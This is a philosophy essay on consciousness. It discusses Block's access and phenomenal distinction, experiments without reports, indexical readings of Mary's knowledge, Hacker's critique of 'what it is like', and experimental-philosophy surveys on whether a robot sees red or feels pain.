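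It is also possible that people rebuilt the experience afterwards, when the sudden silence turned an unconscious trace into a conscious memory. Amir and colleagues point out that late cues like Sergent's make people experience something as happening now, whereas their own participants realised they had been hearing a sound earlier. But a memory constructed at that moment could also present the sound as past.

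Some participants may have heard the hiss faintly and not counted it as "something", much as Phillips supposes that patients with blindsight see faintly and do not call it seeing. The pattern over time gives this some support. In the first four trials with a hiss, people were more likely to deny hearing it and then notice it stop than to hear it while it played. After that, the reverse was true, perhaps because they had learnt what to listen for. Amir and colleagues concede that they could not completely rule out unconscious processing, and that doing so may be impossible until there is an agreed way to tell it apart from experience without access.

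### Experiments without reports

The dispute over access also divides neuroscientists. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, sort theories of consciousness into sensory and cognitive ones. Sensory theories are mostly meant to explain what content a person can experience and what makes one experience differ from another. According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, for example, experience arises when activity loops back and forth within the brain's sensory areas, whether or not the person can report it. Integrated information theory explains experience by how a system differentiates and combines information. Cognitive theories are mostly meant to explain why a person experiences a content at all. According to global workspace theory, the brain has to broadcast the content. According to higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's,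 the person must represent her own state. Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, therefore treats Block's overflow argument as an important challenge to higher-order theories.

Cognitive theorists usually attribute access to networks that include the frontal cortex. Sensory theorists suspect that the frontal activity in many experiments comes from reporting. Experimenters tested this by removing the reporting task.

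Frässle and colleagues used *binocular rivalry*, in which each eye sees a different image and the person's experience switches between them. The researchers could tell which image a person was experiencing from eye movements and pupil size, so nobody had to report it by pressing a button. To simplify slightly, frontal activity distinguished these switches only when people reported them. Without reports, only activity further back in the brain did.

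Phillips thinks we can learn less about access from this than it seems. Studies of this kind usually compare real switches with a "replay", in which the pictures themselves change, and then subtract the activity that both produce. This is a good way to find out what *causes* a switch. But if the frontal cortex is needed to experience any image, it should be just as active during the replay, and the subtraction will remove that activity. Frontal activity might also be necessary for every experience without varying from one image to the next. Block accepts a similar distinction between the *core* neural basis, which makes an experience one of a face rather than a house, and the *total* basis, which is everything that has to be in place for there to be any experience. An experiment that measures only differences between images can miss part of the total basis.

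More fundamentally, people who do not have to report what they see can still have access to it. They could say which image they were seeing if asked, and they may well be thinking about it. To reduce such thoughts, Brascamp and colleagues used rival patterns of moving dots so alike that people could not notice switches from one to the other, and found no difference in frontal and parietal activity. But their analysis could have missed a difference, and if nobody notices a switch, it is hard to be sure that the experience changed.

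Mudrik and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that both camps must revise their claims. Removing reports greatly reduces frontal activity but leaves activity in sensory areas much the same, which counts against the idea that consciousness requires activity across the whole brain. But most of the studies link some part of the frontal cortex to conscious vision, which counts against the claim that sensory areas are enough. Experiments on longer-lasting images also matched some of each side's predictions. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image, as integrated information theory implies. Frontal and parietal areas showed brief bursts of activity, as the workspace theory implies, though mostly when an image appeared and less often when it disappeared.

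### Whether the question is scientific

Cohen and Dennett argue that Block's view is not scientific because it can't be tested. In their view, scientists can study consciousness only through what people do with it, such as speaking or pressing a button, so no evidence could confirm or refute a theory that separates experience from all such functions.

Phillips answers that this would at most rule out experience with no function, which is a much stronger claim than Block's. Cohen and Dennett themselves count emotional reactions as functions that can reveal consciousness, but reacting emotionally is not the same as reporting, reasoning or planning. A woman too dazed to think or speak about her burnt hand might still be distressed by it. Block can also say that people experience contents that are only indirectly available, like the characters in Sperling's grid before the tone, and that even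 indirect availability is a function.

Phillips adds that it is just as unclear how anyone could confirm that experience *does* require access. If Block's claim is unscientific because it can't be tested, so is its denial. Phillips recommends humility, but he does not say that the question can never be investigated.

### Two types of consciousness or two conditions

Mudrik and colleagues trace the impasse to Block's original distinction. They accept that experience and access are different concepts, but think he went wrong in treating them as two types of consciousness. In their view there is one type, and every conscious state has to meet two conditions:

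- **The phenomenal condition:** the brain has organised some information in a way that could give it a distinctive feel from the first-person perspective. They call such information "potentially phenomenal".
- **The access condition:** the information is integrated with other systems, so that it can have at least a minimal influence on thought or behaviour.

Information that meets only one of the conditions is unconscious. A superblindsighter's visual state would involve access without a potential feel, as would the states of an artificial intelligence that could use information about itself but felt nothing. Until he noticed the drill at noon, the man would have had the potential feel without the access, so he would not have been conscious of the noise.

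Mudrik and colleagues compare sensory and cognitive theories with two theories of colour vision that competed for a long time. One was based on three basic colour responses and the other on opposing pairs of colours, and each turned out to describe a different stage of the same process. If sensory and cognitive theories are related in the same way, researchers should compare sensory theories with one another on what gives a content its potential feel, and cognitive theories with one another on what gives the system access to it. Mudrik and colleagues also allow that each condition might strengthen the other. A clearer pattern of sensory activity might attract attention, which would make the pattern clearer still, much as a change in voltage opens channels in the membrane of a firing nerve cell and the open channels change the voltage further.

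On their definition, experience cannot overflow access, but it can overflow report, because memory and language may prevent people from describing everything they have access to. They consider this definition an advantage because nobody would still have to explain how an experience without access differs from unconscious processing.

Liad Mudrik also worked on the experiment with the hiss, which she and her colleagues presented as the closest yet to direct evidence of experience without access. Two years later, she and new co-authors classified any such state as unconscious, though they said it can become conscious in retrospect once the person gains access to it. The experiment's results fit both descriptions.

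Phillips's reply, *In defense of a distinction* (2026), first addresses the charge that Block was confused. Block's distinction can be restated as one condition for feeling and another for access, and his claim is that a state could meet the first without the second. Mudrik and colleagues agree that the two concepts differ, so Phillips cannot see what the confusion is. He finds one hint of it in their remark that information cut off from any possible influence on behaviour remains unconscious. But this is the same mistake he found in Cohen and Dennett, because Block never said that experience could be cut off in this way.

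Phillips also objects that the proposal reinvents Kriegel's distinction between qualitative and subjective character. Mudrik and colleagues use their phenomenal condition to explain why an experience feels the way it does, and their access condition to explain why there is any experience at all. Block had drawn a similar line between the core neural basis of an experience and the rest of its neural basis. Phillips thinks these distinctions are important, but he does not see how giving them Block's labels could make Block's original distinction unnecessary, since those labels could be given to any two things.

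The match with Kriegel is not quite exact, because his two kinds of character never occur apart. Mudrik and colleagues allow information to meet the phenomenal condition on its own, but only because the condition requires no more than a *potential* feel. Phillips's main objection is that the proposal settles the question by definition. Block says there can be an actual feel without access, but Mudrik and colleagues use "P-without-A" for a merely potential feel without access, so anyone who adopted their vocabulary would need a new term for what Block means. Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace". He says many controversies would end if everyone accepted it, but only because everyone would then agree.

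Phillips seems right that the definition doesn't settle the question, but Mudrik and colleagues also offer some evidence, which is that frontal activity remains when people make no reports. A sensory theorist could take this activity to be an effect of experience, such as a shift of attention, rather than part of it. The two sides could reasonably disagree about this evidence without redefining consciousness.

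The access condition also has trouble with ordinary cases of unconscious perception. In masked priming, for example, a word that people say they never saw influences their answers. If a minimal influence is enough for access, such a word meets the access condition. Mudrik and colleagues would then have to say that the word lacks even a potential feel, or that access requires more than they have specified. They leave the exact mechanism of access open, and until they specify it, their definition cannot settle the disputed cases. Under a weak standard, Block might even be able to keep counting the man's experience of the drill as conscious, since the noise could have made him raise his voice long before noon.

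Phillips returned to the proposal in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary on another paper with four of the same authors. He argues that even if every laboratory adopted the best available measures, sensory and cognitive theorists could both explain all the responses people gave. They would still disagree about which responses indicated experience, and sensory theorists would have no reason to accept a definition that rules out their view.

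### What would change minds

Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, suggests studying consciousness as scientists study a natural kind such as water. People first identified water as a liquid, but once they knew what it was made of, they could recognise that ice was water too. Similarly, researchers could begin with cases in which people report experience and look for other signs that go with it, such as certain patterns of brain activity or kinds of learning. They would then check whether these signs form one cluster or two. One cluster would be good evidence that experience requires access, while two would be some evidence that it does not, since one might be experience and the other access.

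Phillips doubts that even this would settle the matter. Dehaene and Naccache already accept that some information is ready to enter the workspace but has not yet entered it. They could identify the first cluster with this *preconscious* information, and the second with experience and access together. A single cluster would not be decisive either, because it might show only that access has a unified mechanism and experience does not. Phillips also doubts that researchers could agree on where to begin, since some trust only people's reports of awareness, while others count any better-than-chance performance as evidence of awareness.

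Recording people's brains during the experiment with the hiss, as Amir and colleagues suggest, might give a more persuasive result. The recordings would have to cover the period before the hiss stopped, when participants said they heard nothing. If information about the hiss was already reaching the systems for reasoning and report, the experiment would no longer support Block's side, because the participants would have had access after all. The access hypothesis would be harder to defend if the hiss produced the same activity in sensory areas as one that people said they could hear, with no sign of wider access, and if that activity never appeared in cases of perception that both sides call unconscious. Defenders of the hypothesis could still call the activity preconscious, but they would need a reason other than the lack of access.

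## Does the scientist lack a feeling or a position?

A scientist deaf from birth could study every recording of a listener's brain, however detailed, and, it seems, still not know what a hiss sounds like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Robinson described such a scientist in 1982, the same year that Jackson introduced Mary. Both scientists seem to be ignorant of a feeling. But there are also things a reader can't learn from a textbook that have nothing to do with feelings, such as where she is sitting. If Mary's ignorance is of that kind, it doesn't threaten physicalism, since nobody thinks that not knowing where you are is evidence of non-physical properties.

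### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor. He pushed his cart around a tall counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and the trail grew thicker with each circuit. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess".

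"I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*, words whose reference depends on who says them, where and when. Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". He might have been thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. But suppose he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. Then his belief that the bearded philosopher was making a mess would be false, but his belief "I am making a mess" would still be true.

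Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who, where or when one is. Two lost campers could mark the same sentences in their guidebook as true and still disagree about where they are.

The campers may lack information about the area, but Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know these facts, but neither knows which god he is.

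Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. To learn that a proposition is true is to rule out the worlds in which it is false. The gods have ruled out every world except their own, so they have no propositions left to learn. Yet neither knows which god he is. Lewis concludes that the first god needs to ascribe a property to himself, that of living on the tallest mountain, rather than learn another proposition. He has this property and the other god lacks it, although they live in the same world.

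Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reject the increasingly influential view that the gods' puzzle is the same kind of puzzle as the ancient astronomers' discovery that Hesperus is Phosphorus. They do so partly because objective information alone cannot resolve ignorance about oneself. The astronomers could have learned what they wanted to know from more astronomy, but the gods already have all the objective information and are still ignorant about themselves. Mary resembles the gods in this respect, because she has read everything and still has something to learn.

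### Which of these people is me?

Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, raises a puzzle that resembles the gods' predicament. He imagines a description of the world that includes everyone's perspective, including that of Thomas Nagel, or TN, but favours none. The description seems to have no room for the further fact that TN is *him*. Nagel is not a solipsist, and he accepts that if the world has no particular point of view, it contains no irreducibly first-person facts. But nothing is clearer to him than that he is TN, so a description that leaves this fact out still seems incomplete.

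Nagel also asks how he can be anything as specific as a particular person. When he thinks about the universe as a whole, he sees TN as a creature occupying a tiny part of space and time, and his connection with that creature seems arbitrary to him.

### Mary's discovery as a discovery about position

In *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, Perry (2001) uses such words to defend physicalism. He starts with the philosopher A. C. Ewing, who challenged materialists to put a hand on red-hot iron and notice how different the pain is from anything a physiologist could observe in the brain. Perry accepts that they seem different, but points out that "this feeling is that brain state" is an identity statement. For it to be true, the two expressions must refer to the same thing, which they can do even if we can't learn anything about one from the other. The first expression also contains "this",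 which is a demonstrative, a word people use to point, and demonstratives cause puzzles of their own.

Perry says Mary's discovery involves a demonstrative too. When she sees her first tomato, she thinks "so seeing red is like *this*", and "this" picks out a physical property of her experience. She had already read about that property in her room but could not think of it as "this", because she had no such experience to point to. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam and thinks he is in Venice. He may know that John is in Amsterdam but have forgotten that he is John. Many philosophers would say that when he finds out where he is, he learns no new fact about where anybody is and only gains a new way of knowing an old one. Perry thinks the same of Mary.

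Crane also compares Mary with someone who is lost, but he thinks that Mary, the shopper and Vladimir in the forest all learn new facts, which he calls subjective. He denies that these facts add any objects or properties to the world. Vladimir's discovery involves a man, a forest and a location, all of which science can describe.

Crane suspects that physicalists feel obliged to say that physics states all the facts because they picture a book with every truth about reality written in it. But no book could express what Vladimir expresses by saying "I am here". In Crane's view, physicalists need only the claim that physics is causally closed, which means roughly that physical events have no causes outside physics. This claim doesn't limit how people come to know things.

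Perry therefore relies on the comparison more than Crane does. Perry needs Mary's new knowledge to be demonstrative, while Crane only needs it to depend on the knower's circumstances, as Vladimir's does. Crane's definition of a subjective fact mentions experience *or* position, so it covers Mary whichever of the two she lacked.

### What an outside observer would still not know

In *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, a commentary on Perry's book, Chalmers (2004) agrees that Mary gains a demonstrative thought but denies that it is the important one. Suppose Jill shows Jack her favourite shape, a circle. Jack can think "Jill's favourite shape is this" and also "Jill's favourite shape is a circle". These are different thoughts, because it is informative to add that *this* is a circle, when Jill might have been showing him a square. Mary can likewise think that seeing red is like this,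 and that it is like R, where R is her concept of the reddish quality itself. Perry has explained the first thought, but Chalmers says the knowledge argument depends on the second.

A defender of Perry might doubt that Mary has two thoughts. Jack can compare a circle with other shapes he knows, but when Mary sees a colour for the first time she has nothing to compare it with, and it isn't obvious what "this is R" tells her. Chalmers replies that Jack could be seeing a circle for the first time too. The difference is easier to see after the tomato has gone, because Mary can no longer point to the experience but, if she remembers it well, still knows what red looks like.

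Chalmers has another argument that doesn't depend on counting Mary's concepts. Suppose he knows every physical truth, but has a duplicate on the other side of the world and can't tell whether he is in the United States or Australia. An outside observer with the same physical knowledge would not share his ignorance. She would know that person A is in Australia and person B is in the United States, which is all there is to know about their locations. But if she watched Mary leave the room, she might have no idea what seeing red would be like for Mary, even though she already knows her own location.

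In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers considers whether Mary's ignorance would be cured if she had, along with all her science, every self-locating truth about who she is, what time it is and what she is pointing to. Knowing "this is R" would certainly help, but self-locating truths only tell a person where she is on an objective map, as an arrow marked "you are here" does. "This is brain state B" could be one of these truths, because Mary's map of the physical world shows brain states. "This is R" could be one only if the map already showed R, and then Mary could have learned about R in her room.

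If never having seen red counted as being badly placed, the observer would be badly placed too, and Mary's ignorance would again be a matter of position. But "position" would then mean little more than what experiences someone has had, and the comparison with the shopper would no longer explain anything.

Robert Stalnaker's objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, helps show where the comparison does work. Marianna saw colours in her strangely furnished house before she found out which of them was the colour of the sky. Her second discovery is a bit like Vladimir's, because she is matching something in front of her to something she had read about. Stalnaker says that Perry's examples resemble this second discovery, but that the first stage is when people learn what it is like to see a colour.

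Stalnaker's own proposal is that what Mary learns cannot be detached from her situation. He compares it to a bomb disposal expert who points at the ground and says that a bomb is buried *there*. Someone who was not present could know the exact coordinates and still not know quite what the expert knew. Stoljar replies that such a person couldn't entertain the expert's thought, whereas Mary, while still in her room, can wonder about what she will later learn.

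I think Chalmers's objections show that Mary lacks more than knowledge of her position. They do not show that physicalism is false. He says that a physicalist could accept his account of Mary's concepts and still hold that R and some scientific concept pick out the same property. His case against physicalism needs further premises about what is possible.

Crane's position suffers less than Perry's, since he never said that Mary's knowledge was the same kind as Vladimir's. But Vladimir's discovery seems harmless partly because an onlooker with a good map would have missed nothing, while an onlooker can miss something about Mary. Crane therefore has to rely on his more general point that a limit on what people can learn from science isn't a limit on what science can be about.

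### Four knowers

To test whether someone can have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other, consider Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac in an example Lewis borrows from Perry. Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he has read a biography of himself without realising who it is about. Suppose he also knows all of physical science, has normal colour vision and remembers how red looks.

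| Knower | Knows what red looks like | Knows who and where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, outside the room | Yes | Yes |
| Mary, in the room | No | Yes |
| Lingens, in the library | Yes | No |
| One of the two gods, if he is colour-blind | No | No |

Mary outside the room is the least useful of the four cases. When she sees the tomato, she learns what red looks like and also that she is seeing red now. Because she learns both at once, her case can't show which of them her books left out.

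While in the room, the scientist can know her name, her address and the exact time, and still not know what red looks like. So knowing one's position isn't enough to know what a feeling is like.

Lingens's case shows that knowing one's position isn't necessary either, at least if position means who and where one is. If he burnt his hand on a radiator, he would know from the inside that it hurt, even though he couldn't tell a nurse who he was. In a similar story by Robert Howell, a man whose job is to find out whether robots can be conscious discovers that he is a robot. Presumably he knew all along what it was like to have experiences, but didn't know that they were a robot's.

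But Lewis points out that Lingens can still ascribe to himself the property of being in a certain perceptual situation, which he uses to work out where he is. He can also think "I am in pain". It is hard to imagine someone who knew her pain from the inside, as an adult does, but could not think even that. A minimal kind of self-location may therefore come with knowledge of one's present feelings, though it falls far short of knowing which person one is.

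The colour-blind god doesn't know what red looks like or which mountain he lives on, and each gap needs its own remedy. A messenger could tell him that he lived on the tallest mountain without teaching him what red looks like, and someone could cure his eyes and show him a tomato without teaching him which mountain he was on. He might still have a life full of experiences, such as the feel of cold air, the sight of grey cliffs and the weight of the manna in his hands. These would be subjective in the felt sense whatever he failed to know.

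Knowledge from the inside belongs with the first column. The woman with the burn has to be in a certain position to know her pain in this way, because she has to be the one who has it, but her knowledge is about the feeling, that it hurts and how it hurts. The nurse knows exactly who is hurt and where the patient is sitting, but this doesn't give the nurse the patient's knowledge. People can also learn about their own position from outside, as Lingens would if a librarian recognised him and told him his name.

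Whether the felt and *perspectival* readings differ depends on which facts count as perspectival. If they include facts about which person one is, the cases suggest that the readings do differ, because someone can know all about the feeling without knowing those facts. Lipman could accept everything in the table and keep his view. His perspectival fact about Lucy is that the tomato appears red. This fact isn't about who anyone is, and by his definition it holds from her standpoint exactly when she has the experience.

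### Whether Nagel confuses the two

*Perspectival, subjective, and worldly facts* (Carruthers 2009) argues that Nagel's main arguments fail because they conflate notions that philosophers should keep distinct. The facts it discusses include perspectival facts and what Carruthers calls "myness" facts. The puzzle about TN shows why someone might want such distinctions. Only one man can truly think "I am TN", but it doesn't follow that the world contains an extra fact for the thought to describe. Carruthers's *Explaining the phenomena* treats feelings similarly. Like Loar, Carruthers thinks people have concepts for simply recognising their own experiences, which leaves a gap between those concepts and scientific ones. The properties that the concepts pick out may still have an explanation.

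Malcolm (1988), in *Subjectivity*, criticises *The View from Nowhere*, the 1986 book in which Nagel calls the subjectivity of consciousness an irreducible feature of reality. Malcolm endorses Elizabeth Anscombe's claim that "I" is not a name, or any other kind of expression whose role is to refer to something. If she is right, "I am TN" doesn't say that a thing called "I" is the same as a thing called "TN", any more than "it is raining" says that something called "it" is raining. There would then be no fact of identity for Nagel to be puzzled by. (Nagel had discussed the puzzle at greater length in *The Objective Self* (1983), written for a volume in honour of Malcolm's seventieth birthday.)

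Anscombe's claim that "I" refers to nothing is hard to accept, because when the woman says "I have burnt my hand" and the nurse says "she has burnt her hand", they seem to agree about somebody. Even if Anscombe is right, a god who becomes able to say "I live on the tallest mountain" has learnt something. Lewis can describe what the god has learnt as a property he now ascribes to himself, without any special fact of identity. So Malcolm may be right that Nagel has misdescribed the knowledge, but the ignorance would still be real.

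The best defence of Nagel is that his argument about experience doesn't depend on "I". In the 1979 lecture he discusses experience first, and says he is changing the subject slightly when he turns to the self. His example in the earlier part is how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach. He thinks that even a very complete objective account of the cockroach's sense of taste would not tell us exactly how they taste to it. Finding out which creature one is wouldn't help. Nagel also says that a being with unlimited imagination could understand it all, so the missing knowledge doesn't require being the cockroach. A scientist with the objective account therefore lacks something much closer to a feeling than to a position, and Malcolm's point about "I" doesn't affect this part of Nagel's argument. Carruthers's point about concepts is more of a threat to it.

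Nagel's conclusion is also milder than talk of special facts suggests. He says that objectivity is primarily a method of understanding, and that not everything real can be understood this way. Williams, in *A Passion for the Beyond*, finds it unclear how Nagel's slogan "reality is not just objective reality" expresses this, since on Nagel's account objectivity isn't a way in which things exist. Physicalists can accept Nagel's claim about method. Van Gulick, in *Consciousness, Subjective Facts, and Physicalism*, argues that one form of physicalism predicts that some facts are subjective in the epistemic sense used in Nagel's bat paper.

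Nagel's account of the self is harder to defend. He tries to solve his puzzle without irreducibly first-person facts. He suggests that each person contains an *objective self*, which can form a conception of the world from no point of view but ordinarily sees the world through one person. On this view, when Nagel thinks "I am TN", he recognises that the objective self forming this conception is also looking out through TN. He says that a world without a centre can include this fact.

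But each of Lewis's gods could know all such facts, including that there are two objective selves, one looking out from the tallest mountain and one from the coldest, and still not know which was his. He would have to identify his own as the one forming *this* conception, and "this" is an indexical just as "I" is. Nagel believed he could show that his puzzle didn't come from misunderstanding the logic of such words, but in the lecture he offered his solution instead, on the ground that any problem with a solution must be real.

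## What counts as the basic datum on each reading

Nagel and Malcolm disagreed about whether "I am TN" states a fact that needs explaining. Philosophers can disagree about the burnt hand in the same way, because each reading of "subjective" starts from a different claim about it, as does the view that only access, judgement and report need explaining.

| Position | What it takes as given | Who could deny it without absurdity | What explaining it would require |
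|---|---|---|---|
| Felt | Her hand hurts like this | Almost nobody, if it means only that she feels something; illusionists, if it means that her pain has a real feel as well as causes and effects | Why her state feels like anything, and why it feels hot and sharp |
| Known from the inside | She knows that it hurts in a way the nurse can't | Anyone who thinks "know" is the wrong word for how she stands to her own pain | How she comes by this knowledge |
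| Given to someone | The pain is present to her and not to the nurse | Nobody, if it means only that she is the one in pain; many people, if it means that she also feels the pain to be hers | What makes a state present to a subject, and to that subject alone |
| Perspectival | "It hurts" states a fact that holds from her standpoint and not from the nurse's | Anyone who thinks that only thoughts and pictures have points of view | How facts that hold for one person and not another fit into one world |
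| Access, judgement and report | She pulls her hand away, judges that it hurts and says so | Nobody, though many deny that there is nothing else to explain | The processes behind her behaviour, her judgement and her conviction that the pain has a feel |

Nobody disputes the claim in the last row, since the nurse can see and hear most of what it describes. But a claim can be hard to deny without covering everything a theory ought to explain. Nobody disputes the blister either, and a theory that explained only the blister would leave something out.

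The perspectival claim looks least like a datum, because Lipman argues for it from the way a red rose appears to someone looking at it. He therefore takes the rose's appearance as given, which is close to the felt claim. His claim that reality contains subjective facts is a theory of that appearance.

### Whether she knows that it hurts

Many philosophers think that the claim that experience is felt and the claim about knowledge are linked. Shabasson quotes Philip Goff as saying of a pain that "when you feel it, you know how it feels", and Levine as saying that the felt qualities of experience "necessitate awareness of them".

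Hacker, in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, denies that the woman knows she is in pain. He agrees that if her pain is severe, she can neither doubt it nor be mistaken about it, but he thinks philosophers since Descartes have been wrong to infer that she must be certain of it. To be certain of something is to have excluded doubt, so she cannot be certain where doubt makes no sense. Similarly, if she could not be ignorant of her pain, she cannot count as knowing about it. "I know I am in pain" means only that she really is in pain. When she tells the nurse that her hand hurts, she is no more reporting a discovery than if she had groaned.

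Hacker's argument requires that mistakes about one's own sensations be logically impossible, which is doubtful when the sensations are milder or more confusing. The blindfolded man who briefly takes an ice cube for a hot iron seems to make a mistake about what he feels. Hacker also says it makes no sense for someone to doubt whether he exists, but it is hard to believe that people therefore don't know that they exist. Still, his position is coherent, and he never denies that the woman's hand hurts. Someone can therefore deny that she knows her hand hurts and still accept that it does.

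### What "what it is like" means

Philosophers usually state the claim about felt experience by saying there is something it is like for the woman to burn her hand. That phrase would be a poor way to state a datum if it were nonsense, or if it made sense only to people who already held some theory.

Hacker thinks Nagel's phrase "there is something it is like" is nonsense. Suppose a nurse asks a woman, "What was it like to burn your hand?" The nurse isn't asking for a comparison, and the woman might answer, "It was horrible." According to Hacker, we can conclude that there was something that it *was* for her to burn her hand, namely horrible, but not that there was something it was *like*, because burning her hand was horrible, not like horrible. He thinks Nagel's phrase confuses a way of saying what something resembles with a way of saying how someone felt about it.

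Hacker also denies that experiences generally have a felt character. Severe pain is awful and roses smell pleasant, but a person walking down a street sees the lamp posts without finding the sight pleasant, repulsive or anything else. She would be puzzled if someone asked her what it was like to see them. Hacker says that experiences differ in what they are experiences *of*. Smelling lilac may be exactly as pleasant as smelling roses, but the experiences differ because one is of lilac and the other is of roses.

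The complaint about grammar does little to weaken the felt reading, which requires only that the woman's answer describe how she felt. Her answer still does that without the word "like". In *Is there anything it is like to be a bat*, Hacker himself accepts that there is such a thing as "how the subject felt" in undergoing an experience, and denies only that it is mysterious.

Hacker's point about lamp posts depends on counting only reactions such as pleasure, boredom and disgust as felt character. Philosophers who talk about what it is like to see a lamp post mean to include the difference between seeing it and walking past with closed eyes. Hacker would call that a difference in what the person perceives. Sundström would agree with much of this because he thinks that what an experience is like depends on what it is an experience of, but he doesn't conclude that seeing is like nothing.

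Paul Snowdon raised a different difficulty. People also use the phrase "what it is like" for things that have no experiences. Niikawa mentions Snowdon's example of asking what it will be like for the British economy to finally enter the eurozone. The question makes sense, so the words alone don't pick out consciousness.

Stoljar deals with such cases by limiting his account to typical contexts. In those contexts, he says, "there is something it is like to *x* for *y* to do a thing" means that *y*'s doing it affects how *x* feels. *x* and *y* can be different people, as when a woman's screaming affects how a nurse feels. When they are the same person, the account defines a phenomenally conscious state as one that, by its nature, involves the person's feeling some way. Stoljar needs "by its nature" because a state can produce a feeling by accident. An unconscious desire to do something wrong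 might make a man feel sick, but that wouldn't make the desire conscious.

On this account, the "for" in "something it is like for her" only identifies the person who feels something, without implying that she is aware of her own state. Gottlieb (2020), in *Replies to Commentators*, complains that many higher-order theorists treat the phrase as evidence for their theory, and that some think it entails the theory. He now agrees with Weisberg that the phrase is useful for little more than pointing out what philosophers want to discuss. Hellie (2007), in *‘There’s something it’s like’ and the Structure of Consciousness*, explains why someone might hope to learn more from it. If the way people talk about consciousness accurately reflects its nature, then working out what the words mean should reveal part of that nature. But that is a large assumption, because ordinary language can be misleading,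 as when people say that the sun rises although it is the earth that turns.

Siewert (2016), in *Experienced Thought and Self-Knowledge*, explains the phrase "what it is like" by the curiosity it expresses. Someone who wonders what durian tastes like to another person can try to imagine tasting it, or can eat some. Trying this with a bag of rocks that weighs over 300 pounds would be pointless, because there is nothing it is like for the bag. Siewert calls a state conscious if it suits, in its own right, this kind of understanding, which people get of at least some states by being in them. Weighing over 300 pounds doesn't suit it in its own right, because there is something it is like for a person to weigh that much only because it also feels some way to her. Strictly, eating durian doesn't qualify either, since a perfect imitation would be just the same to eat, but having something taste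 that way does.

Siewert therefore uses knowledge from the inside to identify feeling. He still distinguishes the two, because a newborn's pain could be suited to a kind of understanding that the newborn lacks, and he denies that having an experience amounts to understanding it. But his account is less neutral than Stoljar's. Dennett thinks Mary could work out from her textbooks how red looks, so he would reject the idea that some states can be understood only from the subject's point of view. He could still agree that people feel something when they burn themselves.

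Philosophers also disagree about whether the phrase belongs to ordinary English. Farrell says in *‘What it is like’ talk is not technical talk* that it does, while Erlend Owesen (2023) argues that philosophers use it as a technical term. Niikawa points out that if it is technical, it means nothing until somebody defines it. Stoljar's gloss avoids this problem by using the everyday verb "feel". But Reuter observes in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that English speakers don't normally say they feel colours or sounds, so the gloss, though very natural for a burn, is rather strained for the sight of a lamp post.

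### What untrained people say about robots

Philosophers often assume that the felt claim is obvious to everyone. Goff writes that almost everyone believes there is something it is like to be a hamster and nothing it is like to be a rock. Sytsma and Machery quote Block's phrase "the common-sense conception of subjective experience" in an early paper on how to test such assumptions.

Everyday English has no word for this conception, so researchers can't ask people directly whether they have it. Reuter searched a database of tens of thousands of conversations with children and adolescents, and the only use of "conscious" he reports came from a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit. The children said "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times. Researchers therefore ask people about particular states, such as pain, and see which ones they group together.

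Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, which a journal published the following year, compared philosophers with people who had little or no training in philosophy. Some participants read about a simple robot, not built to look human, that had to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door. In another version of the story, the red box gave the robot an electric shock, and the robot did not try to move it again. Other participants read the same stories about a human being. Everyone then answered either "Did he see red?" or "Did he feel pain?", with the robot's or the man's name in place of "he", on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). A 4 meant "not sure". Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, reports the average answers:

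| | Human saw red | Human felt pain | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |
| Other people | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |

Seeing red and feeling pain are both standard examples of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery reasoned that anyone who had the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness would say that a simple robot does neither. The philosophers in their study did say this, but the other participants said that the robot saw red and did not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't share the philosophers' concept.

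The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the philosophers also found it easier to believe that the robot saw red than that it felt pain. Their average for seeing red was only about half a point below "not sure", and their answers varied widely (standard deviation 1.94), so some of them presumably thought that the robot did see red.

*Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) sets out to answer the best-known objection, which is that "see red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a visual experience of red, or just using visual information to tell red things from others, and the robot plainly did tell the red box from the others. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested a version of this objection by asking participants to tick every statement they agreed with from a list that also included "detected", "located" and "identified". Only 28 per cent (7 out of 25)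 ticked the statement that the robot saw green.

Sytsma's reply, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, begins with the answers about the human being. Only 57 per cent of participants said that he saw green, and only half said that he detected it, although he had just picked out the green box. Something about the list of statements seems to have discouraged people from ticking them. Sytsma repeated the study with a blue box and 90 people, and 42 per cent said that the robot saw blue. Some statements had mentioned a box and others only a colour, so he then made the wording consistent. Slightly more than half of another 100 people agreed that the robot "saw the blue box".

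This shows that people will say a robot sees even when they have other words for what it does, but not what they mean by "sees". Sytsma thinks participants tend to treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in this context. If so, they may have meant only that the robot could tell the boxes apart.

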